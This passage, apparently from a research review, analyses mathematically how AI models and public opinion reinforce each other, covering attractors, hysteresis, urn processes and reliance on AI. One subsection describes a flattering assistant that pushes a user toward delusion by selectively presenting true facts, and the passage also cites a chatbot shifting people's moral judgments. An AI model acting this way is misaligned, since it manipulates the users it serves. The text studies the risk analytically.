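| 1 | −0.80 | −1.10 | −0.73 |
| 5 | −0.18 | −1.74 | −0.10 |
| 10 | 0.30 | −3.60 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.76 | −19.67 | 0.32 |
| Limit | 1.00 | no limit | 0.33 |

With β = 0.9, the model has nine times the weight of the signal, but the score still settles in the signal's direction. This is because the model only carries over the previous score, while the signal adds a little in the same direction every round. With β = 1.2 and no penalty, the fixed point at −0.5 is unstable. A first score above −0.5 grows without limit towards A, and one below it grows without limit towards B. A penalty of 0.5 reduces the gain from 1.2 to 0.8, and the score again converges from any starting value.

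Hardt concludes that retraining can find the stable signal however strong the model's influence is. But when β is above 1, this result depends entirely on the penalty, which is itself an anchor. A penalty of 0.5 has the same effect as giving one third of the training weight to a fixed, perfectly balanced data set. It pulls every score towards zero, so the public's preference remains but is weaker. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that extra regularization can remove the meaningful equilibria.

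The outcome also depends on what the penalty pulls towards. If the developer penalizes distance from the current model instead of distance from zero, then with β = 1.2 and δ = 0.5 the gain is (1.2 + 0.5)/1.5, or about 1.13, so the loop still diverges, but more slowly than with no penalty. If the developer penalizes distance from the first model, the gain is 0.8 and the loop converges, to a score of 2 if the first model scored 1 and to −1.33 if it scored −1. The final score depends on the starting point because the starting point is now the anchor, as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model.

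Hardt's result concerns the direction of the signal, not its size, and even the direction can change if people are easier to influence on some questions than on others. Suppose two questions have the same stable signal of 0.1 and no penalty. If β is 0.9 on one and 0.5 on the other, the scores settle at 1 and 0.2. The model's score is then five times as high on the question where people are easier to influence, although they would care equally about both without a model.

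One can use the recursion to estimate the gain from three successive models. In the run with β = 0.9, the first three scores are −1, −0.8 and −0.62. The score rises by 0.2 and then by 0.18, and the ratio of the second change to the first is 0.9. Hardt notes that the ratio no longer isolates β if people's response changes over time, which seems likely as they get used to AI.

### Controlling direction without a penalty

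Only the relative sizes of the scores matter for ranking content, so Hardt also considers a developer who rescales the model after every round. The scores on many questions form a vector, and rescaling keeps its length at 1 while letting its direction change. If z is the current vector, the next one points in the direction αf* + βz.

If the feedback β is the same in every direction, the arrow converges to the direction of the signal however large β is, unless it starts exactly opposite the signal. Each round multiplies the tangent of half the angle between them by at most β/(α + β). With α = 0.1 and β = 10, this factor is about 0.99, so convergence is slow. An exactly opposite start is very unlikely with many questions, but with a single question the arrow can only be +1 or −1, so half of the possible starts are opposite the signal. If β is greater than α, a model that starts opposite the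 signal stays there.

Convergence can also fail when feedback is stronger in some directions than in others. Suppose the signal concerns frankness and tact, while people have no settled view on whether a chatbot should be formal or casual and readily follow the model. Let β be the feedback along the signal and M the feedback on formality. If the arrow has components c along the signal and s on formality, one round changes their proportions to

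(α + βc) : (M·s)

At a fixed point with a nonzero formality component, both components must be multiplied by the same factor, M, before rescaling. This requires α + βc = M·c, so c = α/(M − β). Such a point exists only if M is greater than α + β. With α = 0.2, β = 0.5 and M = 1, c is 0.4, and since the arrow has length 1, the formality component s is either 0.917 or −0.917. Both points are attractors, and a small change in the arrow's angle shrinks to 58% of its size each round. The pure signal is still a fixed point, but small deviations from it grow by 43% a round. A model that starts with a formality component of 0.1 reaches 0.50 after five rounds and 0.88 after ten, while one that starts at −0.1 reaches −0.50 and −0.88.

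In both outcomes, the model still leans towards what people wanted on frankness, but chance determines whether it becomes very formal or very casual. This suggests looking for multiple outcomes on questions where people have weak opinions and follow the model easily, even if the same loop has one outcome on questions they care about.

### New data and old data

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that train on a mixture of human text and text from earlier models. He assumes that the human text always has the same distribution and that each new model reproduces its training data exactly. For example, 10% of the new text each round might come from people and 90% from the current model.

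If the developer trains only on the latest text, each round leaves 90% of the distance between the model and the human text. The first model's influence halves in about seven rounds. If the developer instead keeps all past text in one growing pool, each round's human contribution is a smaller part of the total. After t rounds of equal size, it makes up only about 0.1/t of the pool, and the distance becomes

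distance' ≈ (1 − 0.1/t) × distance

Over many rounds the distance falls roughly as t^(−0.1), so it halves each time the number of rounds grows about a thousandfold (2¹⁰). If the first pool is as large as one round's additions, the first model's influence is 81% of its original size after 10 rounds, 66% after 100 and 52% after 1,000. It halves after about 1,500 rounds, or 125 years with a new model every month. If each model were trained only on the latest text, the influence would fall to 35% after 10 rounds and 0.003% after 100.

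Both loops have exactly one attractor, but the second converges too slowly for anyone to see it happen in a human lifetime. After 100 rounds, the distance shrinks by only about 0.1% per round, which would be very hard to distinguish from no change. An early lean that persists for decades is therefore weak evidence that a loop has several attractors.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, reach a matching result for finite samples. They repeatedly estimate the centre and spread of a bell curve from an unlabelled pool of real and generated points. The paper is mainly about model collapse, the decline of models that train on their own output. In this setting, any fixed share of fresh real data prevents collapse. When 90% of the new points are generated, halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data, so halving the error itself again takes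 about a thousand times as much (32 × 32). If generated points make up less than half of each batch, the error shrinks at the same rate as with real data alone, apart from a constant factor.

Labels showing which data are generated would help a great deal. In Turgeman and Tirer's calculations with a million points, 90% to 95% of them generated, discarding the generated points would have increased the effective amount of real data about a thousandfold. A developer who can recognize human text can therefore escape the slow loop. This may not be enough for values, because human text can still express preferences that its writer picked up from a model.

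The share of human text may also fall over time. If it falls in proportion to 1/√t, training on the latest text still eventually removes the first model's influence. With training on a growing pool, some of that influence remains permanently because the human contributions add up to too little, so the final state depends on where the loop started, as in the neutral case.

Slow forgetting can be an advantage. If the first pool consists of text written before chatbots, keeping all past data preserves the values in that text for a very long time, much like slow updating in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues.

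### Whether values contain a stable signal

Hardt's results require that the models do not change some component of people's values, even if that component is small. Ranking a video highly, for example, does not change its quality. It is less obvious that a preference for frankness over tact depends on anything similarly fixed.

Surveys of adults give some support to the assumption. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) analyses 183 questions from the US General Social Survey, which interviewed the same people three times, about two years apart. If people change their minds for good, answers from neighbouring interviews should resemble each other more than answers from the first and last. If people have a fixed baseline and deviate from it only briefly, the time between interviews should make no difference. The paper compares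 the two explanations in 536 data sets, one for each question in each group of respondents. The fixed baseline fitted better in 71% of them and lasting change in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. On questions about gender, the fixed baseline fitted better in 89%.

The comparison deliberately favored finding lasting change, since even a small group of people who changed for good could be enough for a data set to count as showing it. The interviews show that American adults' baselines rarely moved over four years of ordinary life, but they took place between 2006 and 2014, before anyone used chatbots like today's. Vaisey and Kiley caution that settled attitudes could still change if circumstances did, and daily conversations with a persuasive machine would be a new circumstance.

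The experiment by Teng and colleagues gives some evidence against a fixed baseline. Among the 47 people who returned after two weeks, the acts that the chatbot had tried to excuse had an average immorality rating of 7.48 out of 9 before the conversation, 6.98 just after it and 6.81 at the follow-up. With a fixed baseline, the ratings should have risen again by the follow-up, but they didn't. However, two weeks is short compared with the two years between survey interviews, and the sample was small and young. The chatbot also pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle anyway when people repeat them. The comparison items started closer to the middle, so this effect would have been weaker for them, although Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule it out as the explanation.

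Vaisey and Kiley interpret their findings to mean that people form most of their baselines before adulthood. If those baselines then stay fixed, they would be an anchor for life for people who grew up before chatbots. But children who grow up with AI could form their baselines partly under its influence, and the signal would then drift between generations, like the moving tradition in the averaging models. A survey of adults could miss this drift because attitudes could be stable within every generation.

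## Mathematical results on nonlinear responses

Most of the loops so far were linear, but all those with two attractors had a bend, a jump or a limit. A bend makes several stable outcomes possible but does not guarantee them, and the conditions for having several can be stated simply.

### What two attractors require

Suppose a smooth loop has attractors at 0.2 and 0.8. One round leaves each unchanged, so F and x both rise by 0.6 between them, and the average slope of F is 1. By the mean value theorem, the slope, or gain, must equal 1 at some share between 0.2 and 0.8. The same argument works for any other pair of attractors. If the gain is below 1 at either attractor, it must be above 1 somewhere between them to keep the average at 1.

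There must be another fixed point between 0.2 and 0.8. Just above 0.2 the loop pulls the share back down, so the curve lies below the diagonal. Just below 0.8 the loop pushes the share up, so the curve lies above the diagonal. Where the curve crosses from below to above, its slope is at least 1. If it crosses only once between 0.2 and 0.8, that crossing is the boundary between the basins.

If the gain stays below 1 at every share between 10% and 90%, the loop cannot have two attractors in that range. This condition allows strong negative responses, so it is easier to meet than the contraction condition but does not rule out endless swings.

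An S-shaped curve alone is not enough. Take the majority-of-three curve from the introduction, and suppose that people give the model a weight of w and an evenly split tradition the rest:

x' = 0.5·(1 − w) + w·(3x² − 2x³)

The curve is steepest at ½, where the gain is 1.5w. If w is 0.6, the gain never exceeds 0.9, so every public ends up evenly split. If w is 0.8, the gain at ½ is 1.2, and the loop has attractors at about 0.15 and 0.85.

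Whether a steep curve produces two attractors also depends on its position. If w stays at 0.8 but 70% of the tradition favours A, the slope at each share is the same as before, but the whole curve moves up and meets the diagonal only once, at 0.93. With this weight, two attractors exist only if the tradition's support for A is between about 36% and 64%. A model that exaggerates majorities is therefore weak evidence of several outcomes unless we also know how far people follow it and what else they listen to.

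### The log-odds scale

Shares are an awkward scale near 0 and 1, where there is little room left to move. On the log-odds scale an even split is 0, a share of 73% is 1, a share of 88% is 2, and there are no ends. A simple rule on this scale is

logit x' = s + b·logit x

where logit x means the log-odds of x, s is a constant push towards A, and b measures how strongly the next public responds to the lead in the current one. If s is 0 and b is 2, a 60% majority has odds of 1.5, which the rule squares to 2.25, a majority of 69%.

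The rule is a straight line in log-odds, so unless b is 1, it has one fixed point on that scale, at s/(1 − b). Each round multiplies the distance from that point by b.

- If b is between 0 and 1, the fixed point is an attractor. With s = 0.1 and b = 0.5, every public that starts with some support for both values ends at 55%.
- If b is 1, the log-odds move by s every round. With s = 0.1, an even public reaches 73% after ten rounds and 99% after 50. If s is 0, nothing moves, which is the neutral case.
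- If b is above 1, the fixed point repels the share, which goes to 0 or 1 depending on where it started.

With s = 0.1 and b = 1.5, the fixed point is at 0.1/(1 − 1.5) = −0.2, which corresponds to a share of about 45% favouring A. If the share starts at 46%, it rises to 53% after five rounds and 89% after ten. If it starts at 44%, it falls to 37% after five rounds and 7% after ten. In the first case A gains a majority although only a minority favoured it at the start, because the constant push s outweighs the small initial deficit.

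When retraining and uptake both follow this kind of rule, their values of b multiply. A model that exaggerates majorities with a b of 1.5 does not produce two outcomes if people respond to it with a b of 0.5, because the product is 0.75.

The contraction test can fail on one scale and pass on another. With b = 0.5 and s = 0, a view with 1% support rises to 9% in one round. On a scale of shares, the response curve is almost vertical near 0, so a test based on its steepest slope would not guarantee a single outcome. On a log-odds scale, the gap between any two publics halves every round, so the test passes. A failed test may therefore be due only to the choice of scale.

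#### Why retraining can stay linear

Hardt derives the log-odds rule from ordinary training. Suppose a model gives A a score of h, in log-odds, and the share of people who then favour A has log-odds of s + b·h. The developer retrains with the logistic loss, the usual choice for yes-or-no data. The slope of this loss at any score is the share that the score predicts minus the share in the data. The slope is zero only when the two shares match, so the new model's score is s + b·h.

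Here the public share is an S-shaped function of the model's score for every value of b. Yet when b = 0.5 the loop has only one attractor, because the logistic loss inverts that function. An S-shaped response to a model's score therefore doesn't show that the loop has several stable outcomes.

Hardt obtains the same linear rule for other response curves, provided that the developer builds the loss around the same curve. In one example, the log-odds of the public share are a + γ·sin a, where a = s + b·h. Let γ be 0.5, s be 0 and b be 0.9. With the matching loss, the score shrinks by 10% a round and the public ends evenly split. But a developer who does not know the curve would probably use the standard logistic loss, and the rule then becomes

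h' = 0.9·h + 0.5·sin(0.9·h)

The gain at an even split is now 1.35, and the loop has two attractors, at shares of about 94% and 6%. People respond to the model's score exactly as before, and only the loss has changed. Linearity in log-odds therefore depends on whether the training method matches how people respond, which a developer could not take for granted.

### Bifurcation and hysteresis

With b above 1, the log-odds rule always ends in unanimity, because the pressure from a majority grows without limit as the majority does. Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, study a model in which that pressure is limited. Each person chooses between two options according to private preference, random taste and a wish to conform to the average choice. Let y = 2x − 1, so that y runs from −1 when everyone favours B to 1 when everyone favours A. In its simplest form,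 the model requires

y = tanh(h + J·y)

Tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. J is the strength of conformity, and h is the push towards A from all other influences. In log-odds, the equation becomes logit x = 2h + 2J·y, so even a unanimous public adds at most 2J to the log-odds.

Brock and Durlauf's equation describes a state in which people's expectations of one another are correct. It becomes a feedback loop if the y on the right is this round's value and the y on the left is the next round's. J then stands for the combined strength with which the model and the public follow each other.

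The gain at a fixed point is J·(1 − y²), and the slope of the curve never exceeds J. If J is below 1, the loop is a contraction and has one equilibrium. At J = 1 there is still one equilibrium, because the slope reaches 1 at only one point. Above 1, with h = 0, an even split becomes unstable and two attractors appear, one on each side of it. At J = 1.1 they are already at shares of about 75% and 25%. This is called a pitchfork bifurcation, after the shape of a graph of the fixed points against J.

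At J = 1.5 and h = 0, the attractors are at shares of 0.93 and 0.07. Suppose the public is at 0.93 and something starts to push against A, such as a new default in the model or a campaign. The upper attractor exists only while its gain, 1.5·(1 − y²), is below 1, so it disappears when y falls to 0.577, a share of 0.79. At this value, the equation gives h = artanh(0.577) − 1.5 × 0.577 = −0.208, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. At that push, the attractor meets the unstable fixed point below it and both vanish in a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation.

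The table follows a full cycle, with enough time at each step for the share to settle.

| Push h | Share favouring A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.929 |
| −0.10 | 0.901 |
| −0.20 | 0.824 |
| −0.21 | 0.040 |
| 0 | 0.071 |
| 0.20 | 0.176 |
| 0.21 | 0.960 |
| 0 | 0.929 |

The push is zero in the first, fifth and last rows, but support for A is 93% in two of them and 7% in the other. This dependence on past pushes is called hysteresis. Removing the push after the collapse recovers only three percentage points of support. Restoring the old majority requires a push of more than 0.208 in the opposite direction, which can then stop too.

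In a public with no feedback (J = 0), a push of −0.208 would move an even split to about 40%, so dislodging the majority takes a substantial but not extraordinary influence. The size of the required push rises steeply with J, from 0.056 at J = 1.2 to 0.533 at J = 2.

#### Brief pushes and slow collapses

A strong enough push moves the public to the other stable outcome only if it also lasts long enough. Suppose h drops from 0 to −0.5 while support is at 93%. After three rounds, support falls to 59%, and if the push ends then, it climbs back to 93%. If the push lasts a fourth round, support falls to 38% and continues down to 7% after the push ends. The outcome depends on which side of 50% support is on when the push ends. Very close to 50%, chance can decide the outcome, as it does early on in the growing systems that *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) reviews.

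Just past the threshold, support is slow to collapse. At h = −0.21, it stays between 76% and 81% for more than 40 rounds before falling to 4%. If there were one new model a year, someone watching for decades could reasonably conclude that the public had reached a new equilibrium.

The same pattern appears in models built from different equations. *Diffusion-driven pattern formation in an opinion dynamical network model* (2025) finds a pitchfork when its two opinions are evenly matched, and two folds with a hysteresis loop between them when they are not. The folds meet at a point called a cusp. In Brock and Durlauf's equation the cusp is at J = 1 and h = 0, and changing h cannot produce hysteresis when J, the strength of conformity, is below 1.

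The tanh curve also has some support from measurements of language models. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, fitted it to the choices of nine models that had seen the opinions of other AI agents, and it matched well for almost all of 100 pairs of opinions. Measuring how steep the curve is for people requires experiments with people.

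### One user and one assistant

Hysteresis does not require a whole public. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, model a single user who is torn between a delusional and an objective reading of some matter while talking to a flattering assistant. H is the user's log-odds in favour of the delusional reading. Left alone, the user switches towards delusion at rate r₁ and towards reality at rate r₂. The assistant adds a feedback of a·H:

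rate of change of H = a·H − r₂·(1 + e^H) + r₁·(1 + e^(−H))

The feedback strength a is the product of how much the assistant echoes the user and how much the user enjoys being echoed, so either one can stop the feedback by reducing their factor to zero. The other terms grow exponentially with H, faster than the feedback, which prevents complete certainty.

If both rates are 0.5, an undecided state is stable while a is below 1. Above 1, the user comes to favor one reading or the other. At a = 1.5, the formula gives the delusional reading a probability of either 84% or 16%.

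Even a modest tilt towards reality helps a lot. With r₁ = 0.4 and r₂ = 0.6, the delusional attractor does not appear until a reaches about 1.68. Ghosh and colleagues give a² > 4r₁r₂ as a necessary condition for two attractors, or a > 0.98 here. Between 0.98 and 1.68, the response is steep enough somewhere to meet this condition but still has only one attractor, as with the 70% tradition above.

Outside evidence acts like the push h. If it is strong and steady enough, it removes the delusional attractor. An assistant can prevent this without lying, by choosing true facts that support whatever the user already thinks. The evidence then changes with H and adds to the feedback. For example, feedback of 0.8 is below the threshold of 1 in the symmetric case, but selective evidence with a strength of 0.3 would raise it to 1.1.

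Ghosh and colleagues suggest testing an assistant by starting several separate conversations near indecision, each leaning slightly one way or the other, and checking whether the assistant supplies conflicting evidence. The same design would suit a test of a larger feedback loop, because one long run can reach only one attractor, while runs started on both sides of a suspected boundary can reach different ones. However, their equations are untested, and the paper does not estimate the feedback strength from real conversations.

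### Reliance that adapts

The examples so far put a curve into the loop by assumption. A loop can also become nonlinear because people change how much they rely on AI. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a learner with skill q who hands a fraction p of their tasks to an AI with skill a. Both skills run from 0 to 1. The model has two equations:

rate of change of q = q(1 − q)·[(1 − p)(1 − q) − D·p·q]

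rate of change of p = κ·p(1 − p)·[(1 − q)² − (1 − a)²]

In the first, practice raises skill and delegation lowers it, and D is the rate of decay. In the second, the learner delegates more when the AI's expected error, (1 − a)², is smaller than their own, and κ sets how quickly they adjust.

If the share of tasks a learner delegates, p, is fixed, their skill has one stable level, (1 − p)/(1 − p + D·p). With D = 2, a learner who always delegates 30% of tasks ends with a skill of 0.54, whatever skill they started with. If p can change, there are two attractors, and the learner ends either fully skilled and independent or with no skill and completely reliant.

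The reason is that delegating more lowers skill, and lower skill makes delegation more attractive. With a = 0.5 and D = 2, the model has an unstable equilibrium at a skill of 0.5 and delegation of one third. A rising curve through that point separates the basins, so more skilled learners can delegate more without losing their independence. Huang and Vishnoi prove that a better AI moves this curve down, which puts more learners in the basin of complete reliance. They also find both outcomes in variants of the model, such as one where learners pick up some skill from the AI's work.

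#### From skill to values

Skill differs from values in two ways. A test can show whether the AI or the learner did better, but no such test can settle a disagreement about frankness and tact. Skill also fades without practice, and preferences may not. The same feedback structure still applies to values, because the model changes people and that change alters the weight given to the model.

For values, agreement could take the place of performance. Tomašev and colleagues already assumed that people keep using an assistant that agrees with them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a public's tradition gives A 30% support and that a fixed model leans 80% towards A. If people give the model a weight of p, their share is

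x = 0.3·(1 − p) + 0.8·p

If the weight p that people give the model is fixed, there is one outcome. There can be two if people increase p when they are within 20 percentage points of the model and reduce it when they are further away. The gap between people and the model is 0.5·(1 − p), which is below 0.2 when p is above 0.6. A public that starts with p = 0.65 therefore comes to rely on the model completely and ends at 80%, while one that starts with p = 0.55 stops relying on it and returns to 30%. This happens without retraining, so freezing a model does not by itself guarantee a single outcome.

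If the developer instead retrains the model to match current opinion every round, the gap vanishes and reliance rises in every public. The weight on tradition then shrinks so quickly that opinion stops moving before it returns to 30%, at a share that depends on where it started. With retraining, the system no longer has two attractors and is close to the neutral case.

#### A cost to everyone doing the same

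Other effects can cancel the reinforcement. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026), people choose between working alone and using AI, and they tend to copy those who do better. As in Huang and Vishnoi's model, using AI erodes skill. But AI-assisted work also loses value as more people use AI, because the results resemble one another. The model has two attractors only if skill erosion outweighs this loss of value by a margin that depends on how often people switch at random.

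In the paper's worked example, the benefit of AI is measured on a scale where a fully skilled person working alone earns 1. As the benefit slowly rises, adoption stays low until the benefit reaches about 0.925, then jumps. When the benefit falls again, adoption stays high until the benefit drops to about 0.325. Between those values, the benefit alone does not determine how many people use AI.

For values, crowding could mean that people like to stand out, or that an opinion becomes less attractive as more people repeat it in the same words. In either case, the gain would fall as the majority grows. However, Frigerio and colleagues warn that making AI outputs more diverse can make widespread adoption harder to reverse, because it removes part of the disadvantage that was limiting adoption.

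Their simulations also show that people who keep working alone stay more skilled than average, so they have less reason to switch than someone of average skill would. When people rarely change strategy, this difference in skill weakens the lock-in but can split the population into skilled people who work alone and dependent users. By analogy, people who seldom use AI models may keep values that the average doesn't reflect, and describing the public by a single share would then overstate how easily the whole public could tip.

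#### Different regimes are not different attractors

*Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tracks human thinking ability, data quality and model capability. It describes three regimes as people offload more of their thinking to AI: all three quantities grow together, they settle at a balance, or ability and data quality decline while models stall at a level with little diversity. The paper attributes the change to a bifurcation at a critical level of offloading.

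The published equations do not support that last point. They are linear for any fixed level of offloading above zero, and a stability analysis shows that the system approaches the same equilibrium from every starting state. More offloading makes this equilibrium worse, but reducing offloading would undo the damage in this model, with no hysteresis. The critical level in the simulation is the level of offloading at which data quality changes fastest. A sharp decline in some measure of society as AI use rises would not, on its own, show that the decline is hard to reverse.

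### Several values at once

With many values, a disturbance is a list of numbers, and a change in support for one value can affect the others. The derivative matrix collects these effects: each entry gives the change in one value's next share per unit of change in another's current share. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which the loop multiplies disturbances in certain special directions. A fixed point is an attractor if the largest eigenvalue, ignoring signs, is below 1, and it is unstable if that eigenvalue is above 1. (For shares, only disturbances that leave the total at 1 count.)

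Hardt proves that when the rule is linear in log-odds, retraining converges from every starting point if and only if the largest eigenvalue is below 1. Hardt also extends the linear rule to any number of answers.

For other rules, an eigenvalue at one fixed point does not show whether there are attractors elsewhere. One such rule makes each value's next share proportional to e^(K·x), where x is its current share and K is the strength of conformity. With two values, this is Brock and Durlauf's model with J = K/2 and h = 0, where an even split is stable only if it is the sole attractor. With three values and K = 2.9, the largest eigenvalue at an even split is 2.9/3, or about 0.97, so the even split is an attractor. But there are three other attractors, each with one value at about 77% of the support. If one value rises above roughly 38.5% while the other two stay level with each other, its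 share grows to about 77%. A developer who tested only small disturbances around the even split would miss these other attractors.

Checking the eigenvalues at every state is not enough either. Suppose that in one state a disturbance to the first value doubles and passes to the second, and that in another state a disturbance to the second value doubles and passes to the first. The matrix for each state has only zero eigenvalues, but a loop that alternated between the two states could quadruple a disturbance every two rounds.

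The matrix that Mahrous and Di Pietro use for competing developers avoids this problem because each entry is an upper limit that holds in every state. It also records which model influences which, information that cruder tests discard. Suppose nine models form a ring in which each influences only the next, with a strength of 0.5. An older test takes the square root of the sum of the squared influences, which is 1.5 here and does not guarantee a single outcome. The growth factor in Mahrous and Di Pietro's test is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is 0.5, so the ring has a single outcome. The same calculation applies to nine values instead of nine models if one can bound how strongly each value affects the others.

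## Mathematical results on chance and accumulated choices

In most of the loops described so far, the starting share determined the outcome. When people choose one at a time, a few unusual early choices can move the share into a different basin. The effect can last if the choices accumulate, as when a developer keeps every recorded preference and trains each new model on the whole collection.

### The generalized urn

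An urn contains one ball for every past choice, marked A or B, and each new choice adds a ball. The *urn function*, G(x), is the probability that the next ball is marked A when a share x of the balls in the urn are marked A. In the feedback loop, the urn represents the record of people's preferences, and G combines the retraining and uptake responses.

The statisticians Hill, Lane and Sudderth published this model in 1980. According to *Large Deviations Theory of Increasing Returns* (Franchini and Balzan, 2022), the economist Brian Arthur and the mathematicians Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski introduced it independently within three years. They used it to study increasing returns, where each adoption of a product makes the next one more likely. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) gives the example of electric cars, which become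 more attractive as more people buy them because charging stations become more common and production gets cheaper.

If the urn holds n balls, the next one changes the share by an average of

(G(x) − x)/(n + 1)

The share therefore tends to rise where G is above the diagonal and fall where G is below it. Franchini explains that for any continuous urn function, the share converges with probability 1 to a fixed point, but chance may determine which one. *The two-nest ants process on triangle-series-parallel graphs* (Mailler and Varin, 2026) uses a theorem that if G is also smooth, its slope at that point is at most 1. Where the slope is above 1, chance moves the share off the fixed point and the feedback carries it further away. The exception is an endpoint where chance has no effect. If every choice so far is B and G(0) = 0, nobody will ever choose A. Under mild conditions, the share has a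 positive probability of converging to each stable fixed point.

The theorem sets no lower limit on the slope. In an earlier example, people reacted against the model with a slope of −1.5, and the public share swung between 0 and 1 forever. An urn with the same slope settles at an even split, because a single choice barely changes the share in a long record, so the share cannot overshoot by much.

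### From a random limit to monopoly

In the Pólya urn, each person picks one past choice at random and repeats it, so G(x) = x. Every share is a fixed point, which makes this a neutral case. The share still settles, because each choice moves it less than the one before, but at a random value. If the urn starts with one A and one B, all final shares between 0 and 1 are equally likely. If it starts with 50 of each, the final share is within five percentage points of one half about two thirds of the time. In the voter model, copying led to unanimity instead, because people replaced their old opinions and kept no record of them.

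A slight bias removes this range of outcomes. Suppose a developer's data filter accepts A choices only 95% as often as B choices. The urn function becomes

G(x) = 0.95x/(0.95x + 1 − x)

which is below the diagonal everywhere between 0 and 1, so A's share eventually falls to zero. However, the record has to grow about 2,800-fold for the share to fall from 50% to 40%. A slightly biased Pólya urn would look much like an unbiased one for a very long time.

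An affine urn has a straight-line urn function, G(x) = a + bx. If b is below 1, the urn has a single limit, a/(1 − b). For example, if half of all choices copy the record and the other half come from a tradition in which 60% favour A, then a = 0.3, b = 0.5, and A's share of the record converges to 0.6 from any start. The average distance from the limit shrinks in proportion to n^(b−1), where n is the size of the record, so here it halves each time the record quadruples. With b = 0.9, the record would have to grow about a thousandfold to halve the distance, which resembles the slow forgetting of accumulated training data.

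The slope also determines how quickly the effects of early accidents fade. *Limit Theorems for Proportions of Balls in a Generalized Urn Scheme* (Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski, 1987) studies urns that converge to one predictable limit. If the slope at that limit is below ½, the random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it would if people chose independently. If the slope is between ½ and 1, the effects of early accidents fade more slowly.

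The power urn reinforces past choices with an exponent q:

G(x) = x^q/(x^q + (1 − x)^q)

This is the log-odds rule with a slope of q. As Gottfried and Grosskinsky explain, the share converges to one half if q is below 1, and q = 1 gives the Pólya urn. If q is above 1, one side wins all but a finite number of choices. Suppose q = 2 and the urn starts with one A and one B. The second person repeats the first person's choice with probability 4/5. If everyone so far has made the same choice, the third person repeats it with probability 9/10 and the fourth with probability 16/17. In about 54% of runs, every later person makes the same choice as the first.

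The less attractive option can win such a contest. Suppose A is inherently 20% more attractive, so that its term x^q has a weight of 1.2. With q = 0.5, A ends with 59% of the choices regardless of the early ones. With q = 2, the boundary between the basins is where A has about 45% of the choices. If early choices leave A well below that share, B probably takes over.

When q is between ½ and 1, both values' shares approach 50%, but the lead switches between them only a finite number of times. One value can stay ahead forever while its lead shrinks towards zero as a share of all choices, so a lasting lead is not evidence of two attractors.

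### Following the majority most of the time

Franchini and Balzan analyse a rule in which each new customer asks three earlier customers what they bought. With probability p the customer buys what the majority of the three bought, and otherwise buys the other product. The urn function is

G(x) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)(3x² − 2x³)

If people always follow the majority (p = 1), the curve is the S-shaped one from the introduction. In general, its slope at an even split is 1.5·(2p − 1), which is below 1 when p is below 5/6. In that case the record still ends up evenly divided, for example when people follow the majority 80% of the time.

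Above 5/6 the even split is unstable, and there are two attractors:

x = ½ ± ½·√((6p − 5)/(2p − 1))

At p = 7/8 the square root is √(0.25/0.75), or 0.577, and the attractors are at 0.789 and 0.211. One value locks in as dominant, but the other permanently keeps about a fifth of all choices, because one customer in eight goes against the majority of their sample.

The threshold depends on how many people each customer asks. With one person, the urn function is a straight line and the share always converges to ½ if p is below 1. With five people, the threshold falls to about 0.77. As the sample grows, the threshold approaches ½ and the attractors approach p and 1 − p. This matters for AI because a model can learn from a far larger sample than anyone's circle of friends. People who follow the majority of three acquaintances 80% of the time end up evenly split, but they end up split 80 to 20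 if they are just as likely to follow a model that always reports the majority view in the whole record.

Two attractors may have little visible effect. At p = 7/8 the slope at an even split is only 1.125, so a small lead grows very slowly. If A has 60% of the choices, the record must grow about 234,000-fold before A typically reaches 75%. At p = 1 an eightfold increase is enough. A's share could therefore be moving from 60% toward 79% and still appear constant for as long as the record is kept.

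### Choices that ignore the record

Now suppose that a fraction r of new choices ignore the record and divide evenly between A and B, while the rest follow the power rule:

G(x) = r/2 + (1 − r)·x^q/(x^q + (1 − x)^q)

The slope at an even split is q(1 − r). If q is above 1, the curve is steepest there, so the loop has only one attractor when q(1 − r) is below 1. For example, the slope is 0.7 when q = 2 and r = 0.65. The table shows the effect of r when q = 2.

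| Share of choices that ignore the record, r | Attractors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 and 0.95 |
| 0.30 | 0.18 and 0.82 |
| 0.45 | 0.34 and 0.66 |
| 0.65 | 0.50 |

In the feedback loop, r stands for preferences that do not depend on the models, or for training data from people who hold such preferences. If 70% of these independent preferences favour A and r is 0.65, every starting point leads to about 78% for A. Reinforcement enlarges the independent majority but does not create a second stable outcome.

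The proportion of human-written data can be much higher than r. Suppose people write 80% of the new data, but half of them have picked up the relevant value from AI models. Then r is only 0.4. With q = 2, the slope at an even split is 1.2, so there are two attractors, at 28% and 72%.

A large archive can't replace a continuing supply of independent choices, because it determines how many balls the urn starts with but doesn't change the urn function. Even if the first million choices were independent, a record that then grew by the power rule with q = 2 would end in monopoly, almost certainly for whichever value had a clear majority in the archive. *NOVA* (2026) makes a related distinction for AI systems that search for new knowledge and retrain on the results they accept. Retraining can end the continuing exposure that a discovery requires, even if the system had some chance of making the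 discovery at the start, unless it stays anchored to a persistent base distribution.

The condition q(1 − r) < 1 guarantees a single attractor because r is a constant fraction of the additions. Other kinds of independent influence can make an even split stable without ruling out other attractors. Franchini describes a chemical process in which two forms of a molecule promote their own production, with a little spontaneous production of both. It has a balanced attractor and two lopsided ones. A rule of this type for values might be

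G(x) = (0.04 + x⁸)/(0.08 + x⁸ + (1 − x)⁸)

Near an even split, both eighth powers are about 0.004, so the constant terms dominate and pull the share back to one half. Above about 68%, the majority's term is large enough to overcome this pull, and the share rises to about 94%. As in the earlier example with three values, a test that used only small disturbances would miss the other attractors.

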